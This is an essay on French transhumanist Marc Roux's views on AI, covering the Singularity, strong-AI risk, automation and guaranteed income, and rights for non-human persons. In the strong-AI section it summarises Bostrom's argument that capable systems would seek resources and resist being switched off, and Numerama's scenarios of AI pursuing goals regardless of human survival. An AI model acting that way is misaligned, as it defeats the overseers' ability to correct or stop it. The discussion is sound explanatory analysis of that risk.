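# Marc Roux on artificial intelligence: superintelligence, social risks and democratic control

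## Marc Roux and the French technoprogressive movement

Marc Roux is a French transhumanist and the president of the Association française transhumaniste – Technoprog (AFT-Technoprog), France's leading transhumanist organisation. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human life and abilities beyond current biological limits. Roux belongs to its left wing, technoprogressivism, which holds that technical progress should depend on democracy, regulation and fair access. He is a historian by training, not a computer scientist, and speaks about artificial intelligence (AI) as an activist. He doubts the most spectacular predictions, takes the dangers seriously and wants a wide public debate about both.

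Roux uses "strong AI" (*IA forte*) to mean AI with general abilities at or above the human level. Superintelligence, the title of a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The Singularity is a predicted point at which AI progress changes civilisation so fast that nobody can foresee what lies beyond it. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it in 2045, according to a lecture text from EPUdF Auteuil (2023), a Protestant parish in Paris whose lecture series also included Roux. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Bostrom published a founding text on such risks in 2002, according to *Transhumanism and AI toward prosperity or extinction*. GAFA is French shorthand for Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and Roux also uses it to cover Microsoft,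 Oracle and IBM.

### Career and public role

Roux describes his route into the movement in *Why are you Transhuman(ist)?*. He was a medievalist specializing in Byzantium, and his doctoral studies dealt with identities and borders among the peoples of the Balkans. He came to think that all such borders were porous, including those of humanity. He then left academic life, taught for ten years in the Paris suburbs, and was a long-time activist in trade unions and left-wing parties. He now lives in Greece and gives much of his time to the movement. Two profiles disagree about where he taught. *Marc Roux*, from the Paris music research institute IRCAM, places those ten years in higher education, while *Marc Roux*, from the agency Speakers Academy, places them in secondary schools.

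Roux dates the co-founding of AFT-Technoprog to 2009. *Malédiction des objets absents* (Dorthe, 2019), a doctoral thesis on the transhumanist movement based on years of fieldwork inside the French association, gives the official date as 8 February 2010. The two dates are compatible, since a mailing list had existed since November 2007 and Roux wrote to Dorthe in April 2010 that the group had decided more than a year earlier to become a formal association. Its first leaders were Roux as president, Stéphane Gounari as secretary, Alberto Masala as treasurer, and Florent Bergin. Only Roux was still in the leadership when Dorthe finished his thesis.

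Roux is also an affiliate of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a technoprogressive think tank that Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded in the United States in 2004. IEET's *Affiliates* also lists Didier Coeurnelle, who campaigns for longer healthy lives and sits on the board of AFT-Technoprog. The two wrote *Technoprog* (2016), a book that presents transhumanism as serving social progress. Roux organised TransVision 2014 in Paris, the first international transhumanist conference in France. Live Forever Club's *Marc Roux* lists AFT-Technoprog as co-organiser of another TransVision in Utrecht in January 2024.

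Roux says he has spoken at the National Assembly and at the European Forum of Bioethics in Strasbourg, and that the national ethics council and the French Commission for UNESCO have consulted him. He gives no dates or subjects. His list is evidence that officials wanted to hear from a transhumanist, but not that he changed a policy or that AI was the topic.

### Extropians and technoprogressives

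The division that shapes Roux's view of AI is older than his association. Extropianism, the early libertarian transhumanism of California, formed around Max More, a British émigré who founded the Extropy Institute. Extropians trusted markets and individual choice to deliver the benefits of technology. In his 28 January lecture *Entre le désir d’améliorer l’homme et la peur de le perdre*, Roux (2017) describes them as individualist, libertarian and convinced that science would solve any problem. He says they showed almost no concern for health risks, the environment or social equity, and notes that their movement spread along with neoliberal economics.

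Roux says technoprogressives make those neglected questions central. They also accept the most common objection to transhumanism, that it will let some people advance faster than others. Roux argues that in a very unequal society, powerful people will probably use any new technology first to secure their position. Because this has always been true of technology, he treats it as a political problem with political remedies. He separates it from what he considers the properly transhumanist question, which is whether human beings have a fixed essence or are always becoming something else.

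That separation allows Roux to keep the aims of transhumanism while rejecting the politics of the people who pay for most of it. Yet he says in the same lecture that it is mostly the heads of the large technology firms who make transhumanism real, in deep learning and robotics as much as in research on ageing. If so, their politics shape the technology from the start, and a small association has few means of changing that. His [criticism of GAFA](#) follows from this difficulty.

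Hughes's circle uses a similar classification. *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective* places technoprogressives between right-wing futurists and left-wing Luddites, as heirs of the egalitarian Enlightenment. A transhumanist's place in either classification does not determine their view of AI. *Transhumanism and AI toward prosperity or extinction* sorts the currents by their views on AI. At one end are accelerationists who oppose approaches centred on AI safety, and their best-known figure is the investor Marc Andreessen. At the other end are people who want to slow or halt advanced AI. The paper mentions Bostrom among them, although he helped to found the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) and is not opposed to technology in general.

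AFT-Technoprog's own aims are mostly about the body. The statement reproduced in Live Forever Club's *AFT* puts a radically longer healthy life first, with protection of the environment, attention to health risks and social justice as conditions; AI does not appear in it. In the lecture Roux calls this a critical transhumanism and shows where it parts from the bolder promises:

- Many members reject absolute immortality as a religious idea. A conscious mind needs some finite material support, which can never take in the whole of reality, so no individual could ever be certain of living for ever.
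- The association does not support cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival.
- It regards mind uploading as very distant, and Roux adds that the uploaded mind might be a different person altogether, not a continuation of the original.

He is equally suspicious of the Singularity. He hopes for longer youth, new senses and bodily freedoms, relief from inequalities of birth and, perhaps, biological help in reducing aggression and strengthening empathy. He also briefly mentions hoping for contact with other forms of intelligence, artificial or animal. He attaches conditions to all of this, chiefly a reasonable precautionary principle and far more testing before products reach the market.

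### Roux's history of the movement

Roux opens the 2017 lecture with a history of transhumanism to argue that French critics attack a version of it that most transhumanists have left behind. He says that when French commentators discovered the movement in the early 2000s, they described it as it had been when it began in California. Their understanding was influenced by a habitual distrust of American imports and by words that had no French equivalents. His example is "posthuman", which American transhumanists used to mean a greatly enhanced human being, but which many French critics took to mean something inhuman that comes after us.

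Meanwhile, the political views of the WTA's members had shifted. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the association in 1998, and Hughes, who later set out technoprogressivism in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), became its head in 2002. The WTA then surveyed its members several times. According to Roux, it had about 2,000 members, of whom more than 40% identified with technoprogressivism and around 20% were libertarians or extropians.

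Much of his case relies on these numbers, but he gives no survey title, year or response rate. Taken at face value, they show a plurality rather than a majority, since somewhat under two-fifths of the members belonged to neither camp. They also amount to only about 800 technoprogressives worldwide. The numbers are a fair answer to critics who call all organised transhumanists libertarians, but they do little to address concerns about Google.

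Some of Roux's dates are wrong or misleading. He says Bostrom and Hughes founded the IEET in 1998, but they founded it in 2004. His date makes the leftward turn look like part of the WTA's founding. He also goes straight from Hughes's election in 2002 to the WTA's new name, Humanity+, although Dorthe describes members using the WTA mailing list in September 2004. Roux may still be right about the direction of change, but it happened more slowly than he suggests.

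His explanation for the change is less convincing. He suggests that young libertarians of the 1970s became rich industrialists who could no longer say whatever they liked, and that others dropped the word "transhumanism" because it had become a liability. This explains why powerful people would speak more carefully, but not why they, or anyone else, would come to care about equality. Roux himself says the Silicon Valley leaders are not progressives.

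According to Roux, France first had Les Mutants, a radical group of about ten people that faded by 2008, and AFT-Technoprog then became the only lasting and visible organisation. He said in January 2017 that its numbers had doubled every year for the previous three or four years, from a little over ten members to more than a hundred and from a hundred sympathisers to a thousand. He called this growth exponential, but on the next page he dismisses the word as a slogan when believers in the Singularity use it.

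Dorthe's figures broadly agree but show slower growth. He received membership number 10 in November 2010, and he reports that the association had about twice as many members in 2013 and passed 100 in 2017. Growth from 20 to 100 in four years is a little over two doublings, not the four that annual doubling would produce. The 2017 figure comes from an activity report that Roux wrote, so it does not independently confirm the lecture. The association's audience did grow quickly, with newsletter subscribers rising from 501 in 2015 to 1,152 by early 2018.

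### The association from the inside

Gabriel Dorthe was partly an insider. He paid membership dues, joined the leadership's mailing list in 2011 and had access to its monthly online meetings, but he told Roux from the start that he was a researcher and not an activist for the cause. The anti-technology group Pièces et main d'œuvre, which sent someone incognito to TransVision 2014, mocked him along with the transhumanists. Its account, *Trois jours chez les transhumanistes*, is a hostile satire that ridicules one speaker for treating a man with a hammer as an early case of transhumanism. Dorthe's closeness to his subjects is a reason for some caution, but it gave him a knowledge of their working life that the satirists did not have.

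Dorthe found that people who openly call themselves transhumanists nearly always come from the humanities or the arts and have little money, unlike the tycoons who feature in the public debate. They follow the promises of science as interested members of the public and seldom take part in the research. Leadership meetings often ran from half past eight in the evening until after midnight. Members struggled to agree on what transhumanism was, and at a media-training session in November 2015 they spent over an hour discussing what their own terms meant. Dorthe had the impression that the association would collapse if a few very active people left.

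All this supports Roux's claim that the French movement is not a branch of Silicon Valley, but it also qualifies his account of the movement's growing influence. Invitations increased, but members also wrote to conference organisers asking for a place on the programme, and the surgeon and entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre got more media attention in a few weeks than the association had in years.

Dorthe disagrees outright with Roux about the environment. Roux says that AFT-Technoprog puts environmental questions back at the centre of transhumanism. Dorthe, writing about transhumanists generally but with the French association as his main case, finds that they rarely take up the ecological crisis. *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective* acknowledges that even the 2014 Technoprogressive Declaration did not directly address the climate emergency. The association's statutes suggest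 that its commitment grew firmer over time. The purpose clause that Dorthe quotes from May 2014 is about spreading ideas and promoting technologies. The version of March 2017, two months after the lecture, adds technoprogressivism by name and the prevention of health, environmental and social risks. "Technoprog" had been in the association's name since its registration, so the orientation already existed and only the undertaking to prevent these risks was new.

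Dorthe's deeper complaint is that activists organise themselves around "absent objects", technologies that do not yet exist and that they know only from announcements. They debate the consequences at length but pay little attention to who builds these technologies, where and with what materials. He includes overpowering AI and the automation of jobs among the announcements that can take political discussion hostage. This is a serious objection to a movement that wants democratic control, because a public can hardly control a technology whose makers and materials it never examines. Roux partly answers it by naming particular companies.

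### Whose words are whose

Few texts give Roux's views in his own words. The 2017 lecture is the fullest of the early ones, and its six pages include two short passages on AI, one about the Singularity and one about strong AI. He has also written articles for the association's site and for the IEET. *Technoprog* has two authors, so its views can't safely be attributed to Roux alone. Dorthe quotes it on the unsettled meaning of "transhumanism" and on humanity's new power to steer its own biological evolution.

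Texts from the association need even more care. Some are signed collectively and others by one member, and in 2017 two activists other than Roux produced more than half of what it published. Its events also include views it does not necessarily share. AFT Technoprog's *Café-Débat : L’être humain face aux nouvelles formes de conscience* announces a discussion led by Augustin Frey-Trapp, a secondary-school pupil who published a manifesto for equality between humans and AI in June 2025. The announcement shows that the association now hosts discussion of machine consciousness, but it does not state Roux's own view.

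The Technoprogressive Declaration is even less directly attributable to Roux. According to IEET's *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF*, the members of AFT-Technoprog drafted it with Hughes, David Wood of the London Futurists and Amon Twyman of the Institute for Social Futurism. Roux led one of the groups involved, but no sentence in the declaration is attributed to him individually.

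## The 2014 declaration: jobs, guaranteed income and non-human persons

In March 2014, eight months before the Technoprogressive Declaration, Roux posted an article on the IEET site on behalf of Cyril Gazengel, another member of AFT-Technoprog. Gazengel was a computer engineer in the banking industry who gave talks on automation and employment. In *The Labor Transition*, Gazengel (2014) asks whether society should prepare for an "end of work". Roux helped the article reach English-speaking readers but did not add his own view.

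### Gazengel on the end of work

Gazengel accepts that machines have always taken over human tasks and that, in the past, displaced workers found other work. Peasants went into factories, and when factories automated or moved abroad, the workers they no longer needed moved into services. He suspects that this pattern is ending because machines can now do service work too. He notes that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn said in 2011 that it wanted to replace a million workers with robots. Some "lights-out" factories run for thirty days with nobody inside. In his view, expert systems (programs that apply the rules of a specialist field) can replace doctors in diagnosis and traders in finance.

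These examples show that machines can do particular jobs, but to show that an economy is running out of jobs, Gazengel would need evidence that new work appears more slowly than old work disappears. Foxconn had only announced a plan, and the lights-out factories still needed a team of engineers every month. Gazengel concedes that observers disagree about whether the change has begun.

He also tells the story of Heron of Alexandria, who built a rudimentary steam engine in the first century. The sages of the day supposedly rejected it because they did not know what they would do with their slaves. Gazengel admits that this is a fable and that the real obstacle was probably how much energy the engine needed. He tells it to illustrate that a society organised around one kind of labour may refuse a machine that makes that labour unnecessary.

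His most immediate remedy is a universal income, which would keep people out of poverty when they lose their jobs to machines. He also wants free online education, so that people can learn new trades whatever their birthplace or class. His model is an online AI course by Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig at Stanford, which drew 58,000 people. He expects 3D printing and crowdfunding to make it easier for individuals to make and finance their own inventions.

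Gazengel considers the last remedy, human enhancement, far more speculative. People might keep up with machines through genetic changes, implants or mind uploading. In a scenario he takes from the economist Robin Hanson, digital copies of a person work at electronic speed while the biological original lives on what they earn. Gazengel warns that the copies might become conscious, refuse to serve and leave the original with nothing. He also recalls the violence of past eugenics and insists that nobody should ostracise people who refuse enhancement.

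### Drafting the declaration

AFT-Technoprog made social justice the theme of TransVision 2014, and Gazengel spoke there about automation and jobs. According to the announcement in The Kurzweil Library's *TransVision 2014* (2014), almost no earlier international conference on transhumanism had made social justice central. The organisers also wanted to hear from people who expected enhancement to deepen inequality.

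Twyman (2014), in *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF*, recalls a "salon style" meeting on a Friday night at which the declaration took shape. Hughes, Wood and the members of AFT-Technoprog also took part. Hughes (2014) published the text, *Technoprogressive Declaration*, on 22 November and invited others to sign by the end of the year. AFT-Technoprog signed as an organisation. Roux later said that AFT-Technoprog had played an active part in the declaration. He described the declaration as widely signed but gave no number.

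The declaration calls the world "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and says new technology could make it much better or much worse. Its core commitment is the technoprogressive view that human emancipation needs both technical progress and democracy. Much of the text proposes alliances with organisations that defend workers and the unemployed, and with campaigns for reproductive rights, drug law reform, disability rights, sexual and gender minorities and digital rights. It treats individual self-determination as the link between these causes. Hughes also had a strategic reason for the alliances. According to IEET's *What is Technoprogressive Thought?* (2014), he wanted coalitions that could "counter the hegemony of billionaires, neoreactionaries, and corporations" among transhumanists.

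The drafters also call for far more public research into ageing, with universal access to the resulting therapies. They reject any distinction between therapy and enhancement, and they promise to work with movements that aim to reduce existential risks. They want faster approval of drugs and devices, whereas Roux in 2017 wanted far more risk testing before new products reach the market. A regulator could perhaps do both, but the difference is a good reason not to assume that every line of the declaration reflects Roux's views.

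### From job losses to a guaranteed income

The declaration mentions AI by name only in its economic paragraph, which says that AI, robotics and other technologies "increasingly destroy more jobs than they create" and that older people are living longer. It therefore calls for radical reform of the economic system. It says everyone should be free from the necessity of toil, and society should guarantee every human being an income, health care and lifelong access to education.

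The 2014 declaration does not spell out the steps that lead to a guaranteed income. The reasoning is presumably that fewer people will earn wages while more draw pensions, so wages and the taxes on them can no longer support everybody. The declaration also does not say how large the income should be, who would pay for it or whether it would replace existing benefits. These omissions matter because the same label covers very different policies. As La Vie des idées (2017) noted, French politicians as far apart as the socialist Benoît Hamon and the free-market liberal Alain Madelin each defended a version of basic income.

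Longer lives need not strain the system in this way if people stay healthy and fit for much longer, as Roux hopes, because they could then also work for longer. He imagines repeated cycles of training and activity replacing the single sequence of school, job and retirement, which gives most people only one real chance of social success. This is a reason to support lifelong education even if AI never reduces the number of jobs.

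The moral claim about toil is similarly independent of the forecast about jobs. Even if AI created as many jobs as it destroyed, many people would still have to accept dangerous, exhausting or degrading work to avoid going hungry. Anyone who thought this wrong in 2014 would have the same reason to think it wrong in an economy with full employment. Someone could also accept the forecast but reject the moral claim, and respond to mass unemployment with public jobs or shorter working hours. The forecast affects how urgent and how expensive an unconditional income would be, but the case for it can start from the moral claim instead.

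### What happened to jobs by 2026

The forecast has a long history. The French economist Jacques Duboin proposed a "social income" in the 1930s because he expected machines to relieve people of work, and American intellectuals made a similar case in the 1960s. DG Trésor, the French treasury directorate, observes that new jobs made up for those lost in earlier technological revolutions, but it does not assume that the same will happen with AI. It concludes from the research that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on employment, and that some firms blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway.

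The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed the payrolls of between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. The sample includes only firms that stayed in business throughout, so it probably overstates overall growth, but it shows no sign of a general collapse in employment.

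Young workers did much worse. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. This left employment in the exposed group 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Most of the shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the losses were mainly in occupations where AI does tasks in place of people.

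Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller divergence. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. AI is a plausible cause of at least part of the gap.

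In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar problem for people entering the French job market. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) gives the main figures: since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, a gap that is smaller among older workers.

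Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline in the exposed occupations at about 75,000 permanent hires a year, which is not the same as 75,000 lost jobs. Young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. When fewer people leave, firms have fewer posts to fill. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

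The 2014 premise therefore remains unproven twelve years later, at least as a claim about the total number of jobs. It may still come true. Genre and Parpais report that firms in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 companies in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. But the declaration stated its premise in the present tense, and the evidence so far shows only that young people are finding it harder to enter certain occupations.

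This complicates the case for education, the remedy that both Gazengel and the declaration's drafters favour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and courses, while experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. A free online course supplies mostly codified knowledge. If the pattern lasts, young people will need a first job more than another course, and a right to lifelong education would have to include paid practical training to be of much use to them.

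### The objection to a guaranteed income

Critics usually object that people who receive money without conditions will stop working, leaving too few workers to pay for the scheme. Gazengel replies that discouraging work matters much less if machines are doing it anyway, and that experiments in the United States and Canada found only a small reduction in work. A reader commented that in the Canadian experiment mothers had spent more time with newborns and more adults had continued their education, and Gazengel agreed that this was not idleness.

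The reply about machines depends on the premise that jobs are disappearing. As long as total employment holds up, the economy still needs its workers, and a large withdrawal from work would harm it. The argument that a guaranteed income would not cause mass idleness therefore rests mostly on the experiments. They are real evidence, but people who know that a payment is temporary have good reason to keep their jobs, so a permanent income might change behaviour more.

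Neither reply deals with the cost. An income of 1,000 euros a month for 50 million adults comes to 600 billion euros a year before any savings on existing benefits. Gazengel mentions the criticism that the idea is utopian and impossible to fund, and says its defenders have had to find answers, but he does not give them. The declaration does not discuss funding.

The guaranteed income also has supporters well outside the movement. In the working paper *Revenu de Base Universel, Intelligence Artificielle et Automatisation*, Thorpe (2022), a brain researcher in Toulouse, argues that it is essential to any response to AI. In *Le revenu universel, de Thomas Paine à Sam Altman*, Riché (2026) asks whether the technology executives who support it have the same motives as the philosophers and economists who championed it before them. This question matters for the declaration because a guaranteed income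 would keep people fed without giving them any say over the companies that own the machines.

### Persons, human or not

The drafters also promise to work for the expansion of rights to "all persons, human or not". In philosophy, a person is usually a being with certain mental capacities, such as self-awareness, whatever its species. On that definition, some animals might already qualify, and a machine might one day. The drafters neither define the word nor name any candidates. The *Transhumanist Declaration*, a separate statement of the wider movement's principles, commits to the well-being of all sentience, explicitly including future artificial intellects. The technoprogressive clause goes further, because one can care about a creature's well-being without granting it legal rights.

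The declaration first covered synthetic beings in November 2017, when participants at TransVision in Brussels recommitted to it and added ten clarifications. Wood (2017), in *TransVision 2017*, reproduces them. In the last one, the participants "stand ready to extend the rights of personhood" to animals and synthetic life forms as technology gives them greater sentience and sapience (the capacities to feel and to reason). This promise is conditional and does not imply that any existing AI system is a person. It does not specify how much sentience is enough, who would test for it or which rights would follow, and "synthetic life forms" might not include ordinary software.

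Roux is only loosely connected to this clause. He and Coeurnelle signed the conference press release, which Wood also reproduces. The release quotes other parts of the declaration and its update but leaves out the rights of non-human persons. In his lecture that January, Roux had said that a consciousness might one day arise on a non-biological substrate and called such a being a person, but he did not discuss what rights it should have.

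The personhood clause also complicates the economic one. The drafters reserve the guaranteed income for "every human being", but they want to free "all persons" from the necessity of toil. If the machines that replace human workers became persons, they too would have a claim to stop working, and an economy that relied on them to free humans from toil would violate the declaration's own principle. Gazengel's rebellious digital copies raise the same problem, and neither he nor the drafters resolve it.

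The association's Strasbourg group discussed machine consciousness at its café-debate of 14 March 2026. AFT Technoprog wrote in its announcement that humanity is creating intelligences that might surpass its own, and asked how people could avoid repeating the faults of their past through technology. The speaker, Augustin Frey-Trapp, had by then extended his manifesto for equality between humans and AI to all forms of consciousness, including probable extraterrestrial life. Hosting him does not mean that the local group endorses his positions.

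## The Singularity and the risk of strong AI, from 2017 to 2026

Roux's views on machines that might surpass human beings are known mainly from his January 2017 lecture. In it, he dismisses the Singularity but offers the fear of strong AI as the best example of how seriously technoprogressives take risk. He has made no known statement on either subject since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it is unclear whether he has changed his mind.

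### Four objections to the Singularity

Roux says the Singularity looks mostly like a "spiritual eschatology", a religious doctrine about the end of the world. Kurzweil's prediction does resemble one, since he gives a date, expects a total transformation and hopes that people who live to see it will escape death. This likeness can explain why the prediction attracts people, but it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong.

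He also says that the theory's historical foundations have no substance. He gives this objection only one sentence, although it is the one a historian could have said most about. He may have had in mind Kurzweil's chart of milestones, which runs from the first living cells to the personal computer at ever shorter intervals. People know recent events in much more detail than remote ones, so almost any list of milestones will cluster near the present. Someone who drew up such a list in 1500 would probably have seen a similar pattern.

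Roux focuses most on Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. He calls it a conjecture that has already begun to crumble, and says believers in the Singularity repeat a generalised version of it like a mantra. Finally, he objects that they use the exponential curve as a slogan.

The complaint about slogans has some mathematical basis, because an exponential forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(10/*d*) over ten years. That factor is 32 if the quantity doubles every two years, but only about 10 if it doubles every three. Over thirty years, the factors are 32,768 and 1,024. A small error in the doubling time therefore leads to a large error in the forecast, and an audience learns almost nothing from the word "exponential" alone.

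An exponential curve also has no special point. Its value is finite at every date, and any ten-year stretch has the same shape as any other once the scale is adjusted, so the curve alone gives no reason to expect a break in 2045 rather than 2025 or 2100. For a true mathematical singularity, the doublings would have to speed up. If one doubling took two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, an infinite number of them would fit into four years. Physical limits would end the process, but even a short run of this kind needs a cause, and the one usually proposed is AI that helps to build better AI.

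In *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, Leroux and Larivée (2025) argue that believers in the singularity contradict themselves by counting on Moore's law to continue smoothly while predicting a sudden rupture in history. But the two beliefs can be compatible. Steady heating eventually makes water boil, and steady progress could eventually produce machines that do research better than people. Believers still have to say what the threshold is and why crossing it would matter so much, which Moore's law doesn't explain.

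In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil treats Moore's law as only the latest phase of a longer trend in computing power, which could continue after transistors stop shrinking. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and each technology took over as the one before it approached its limits.

Kurzweil's reply is a good answer to the claim that Moore's law is crumbling. Leroux and Larivée themselves note that parallel computing can make up for some of the limits of individual processors, which is the kind of succession Kurzweil describes. They also warn against trusting the industry about Moore's law. In 2022 the head of Nvidia declared it finished while the head of Intel insisted it was still alive, and each had a commercial interest in his answer. However, Kurzweil's reply does not show that another technology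 will always arrive in time, or that more computing power brings a matching increase in intelligence. Roux's objection to generalising the law still holds, even if the law's slowdown is weaker evidence than he thought.

### Strong AI without the Singularity

Roux can reject all this and still worry about strong AI, because the danger is that somebody eventually builds a system more capable than people and cannot control it. That could happen even if Kurzweil's timetable is wrong.

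Bostrom makes that case in *Superintelligence*. He argues that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any aim. He adds that most aims give a system reasons to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off. His best-known illustration is an AI assigned to make paperclips that, without hating anyone, turns everything within reach into paperclips or the means of producing them. None of these steps depends on Moore's law or exponential progress.

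Roux says that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates drew the arguments for their 2015 warnings from Bostrom's ten years of work. Bostrom's influence was real, but Roux oversimplifies it, because Hawking and three other scientists had already warned about superhuman AI in *The Independent* in May 2014, two months before Bostrom's book came out.

He also gives technoprogressives rather too much credit. Bostrom, a transhumanist, took AI risk seriously long before most people did, but his work does not show that technoprogressives as a group did, let alone that the French association had studied the problem. The 2014 declaration had promised only to work with movements trying to reduce existential risks.

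Sceptics have another reason to distrust the example. Leroux and Larivée, following the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, suspect industrialists of acting like firefighters who start fires. Warning against their own creations makes them look responsible, and nobody will hold the warning against them if no disaster follows. This may be true of Musk, but it doesn't explain Hawking, who had no AI company, and it fits badly with later appeals to stop the work altogether. AFP reported in *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) that more than 700 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and has public support. In any case, a speaker's motives don't affect whether Bostrom's argument is sound.

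The greater weakness of Roux's passage is its lack of detail. He gives no probability of catastrophe, no date for strong AI and no technical account of how people might lose control of it. He comes closest to a date when discussing mind uploading, where he says that a consciousness on a non-biological substrate does not seem impossible in the long run but is probably still very far off. But that estimate is about consciousness, and a paperclip-making AI would need competence, not feelings. Strong AI could therefore arrive long before a conscious machine, or even if no machine ever becomes conscious.

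Roux does not explain how things would go wrong, which matters because different dangers need different remedies. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) describes five scenarios, including an AI that pursues its goals regardless of human survival, AI-assisted biological weapons and a nuclear war that an algorithm helps to start. It suggests that the most credible danger may be AI's effect on society through unemployment, disinformation and division. Controls on laboratory supplies might help against biological weapons but would do nothing about a system that resists being switched off. Roux's general call for prevention is compatible with any remedy, so it gives a government little help in choosing one.

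### What the evidence of 2026 changes

Leroux and Larivée go further than Roux by making claims about what AI can do. They write that it cannot make scientific progress by itself. In their account, a machine only processes what people already know, so more computing power makes it faster and more reliable but never different in kind. Their example is a self-driving car, which can drive but can do nothing about a flat tyre. They conclude that AI will always depend on people to improve.

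Much of this is now out of date. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's AI, Claude, had found the proof, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

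No one had a proof to give Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, so Leroux and Larivée could still say that Claude did not work entirely by itself. But the much stronger claim that AI cannot produce anything beyond the knowledge people give it is now false.

A second result bears more directly on the Singularity because it concerns AI that helps improve AI. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. At twice the pace, a quantity that had been doubling every two years would double every year, and would grow 1,024-fold over a decade instead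 of 32-fold.

These results weaken Roux's objection about Moore's law. He was right that a trend in transistors cannot stand in for progress in general, but researchers can now show that AI is advancing quickly by measuring what the models do, and the pace has increased since he said the law was crumbling. His complaint that the exponential is a slogan is also weaker, at least where people measure the rate on a defined set of tasks. It still applies to anyone who extends that rate to the whole of society or to the year 2045.

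A proof found in 2026 does not weaken Roux's comparison of the Singularity with eschatology, which is about the form of the belief rather than the speed of research. It also doesn't weaken his criticism of the theory's use of history, because it doesn't make a chart of ancient milestones any sounder.

The Singularity has not arrived either. METR found that the pace had roughly doubled, but a runaway process would need one speed-up after another, and these would have to extend beyond well-specified tasks to slow physical work such as building chip factories and power stations. The evidence does show that the feedback from AI to AI research has begun. Roux did not discuss that mechanism in 2017, and it is now the best reason to take a version of the Singularity seriously.

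Leroux and Larivée's other main argument is that believers have made their theory impossible to refute, partly by changing the date, but their examples of changed dates are poor. They say the writer Vernor Vinge predicted the Singularity for 2023 and later corrected this, saying he would be surprised if it came after 2030, but both statements are in the same 1993 essay. They also say Kurzweil brought his date forward from 2045 to 2030, but the article they cite for the new date is about immortality, and Kurzweil kept 2045 for the Singularity in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. People can at least check a prediction that has a date. Leroux and Larivée make a stronger case that the word "Singularity" covers too many different events, from conscious robots to the transfer of human minds, which lets believers count almost any advance as confirmation.

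### Transhumanists on AI after ChatGPT

The fullest discussion of AI risk from near the association is *Transhumanism and AI toward prosperity or extinction*. Its author wrote it after ChatGPT's release, originally for the website of the French transhumanist association. That ties the essay to the association's public work, but it does not make the argument an official position, and nothing in it comes from Roux. The author divides transhumanists into five camps:

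- Some expect great benefits and little or no existential risk. The example is Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of research on general AI and president of Humanity+.
- Others think the risk is high but worth taking. The author puts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, here, because he hopes for a century of discoveries in a decade and would rather his own company made the breakthrough than a less ethical one.
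- A more radical group regards machines as humanity's natural successors. Google's co-founder Larry Page once accused Musk of "speciesism" for favouring human beings over future digital minds.
- Effective accelerationists, Andreessen's camp, want technical progress at the greatest possible speed.
- The last camp, Bostrom's, wants to slow or stop advanced AI. It also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading figure in AI safety who began in transhumanist circles.

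The scheme is useful, but it mixes the question of how likely a catastrophe is with the question of what would be worth risking one for. An accelerationist may also think the risk is low, and someone who welcomes machine successors may not regard human extinction as a catastrophe. The author answers this last view with Bostrom's argument that if the successors were not conscious, the universe could be full of technical marvels with nobody there to enjoy them.

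Roux shares Bostrom's concern, but in 2017 he asked for prevention and wide debate rather than a halt. He does not fit exactly into any camp, but he is probably closest to those who want to slow down, especially those who make public support a condition, as the signatories of the 2025 appeal did.

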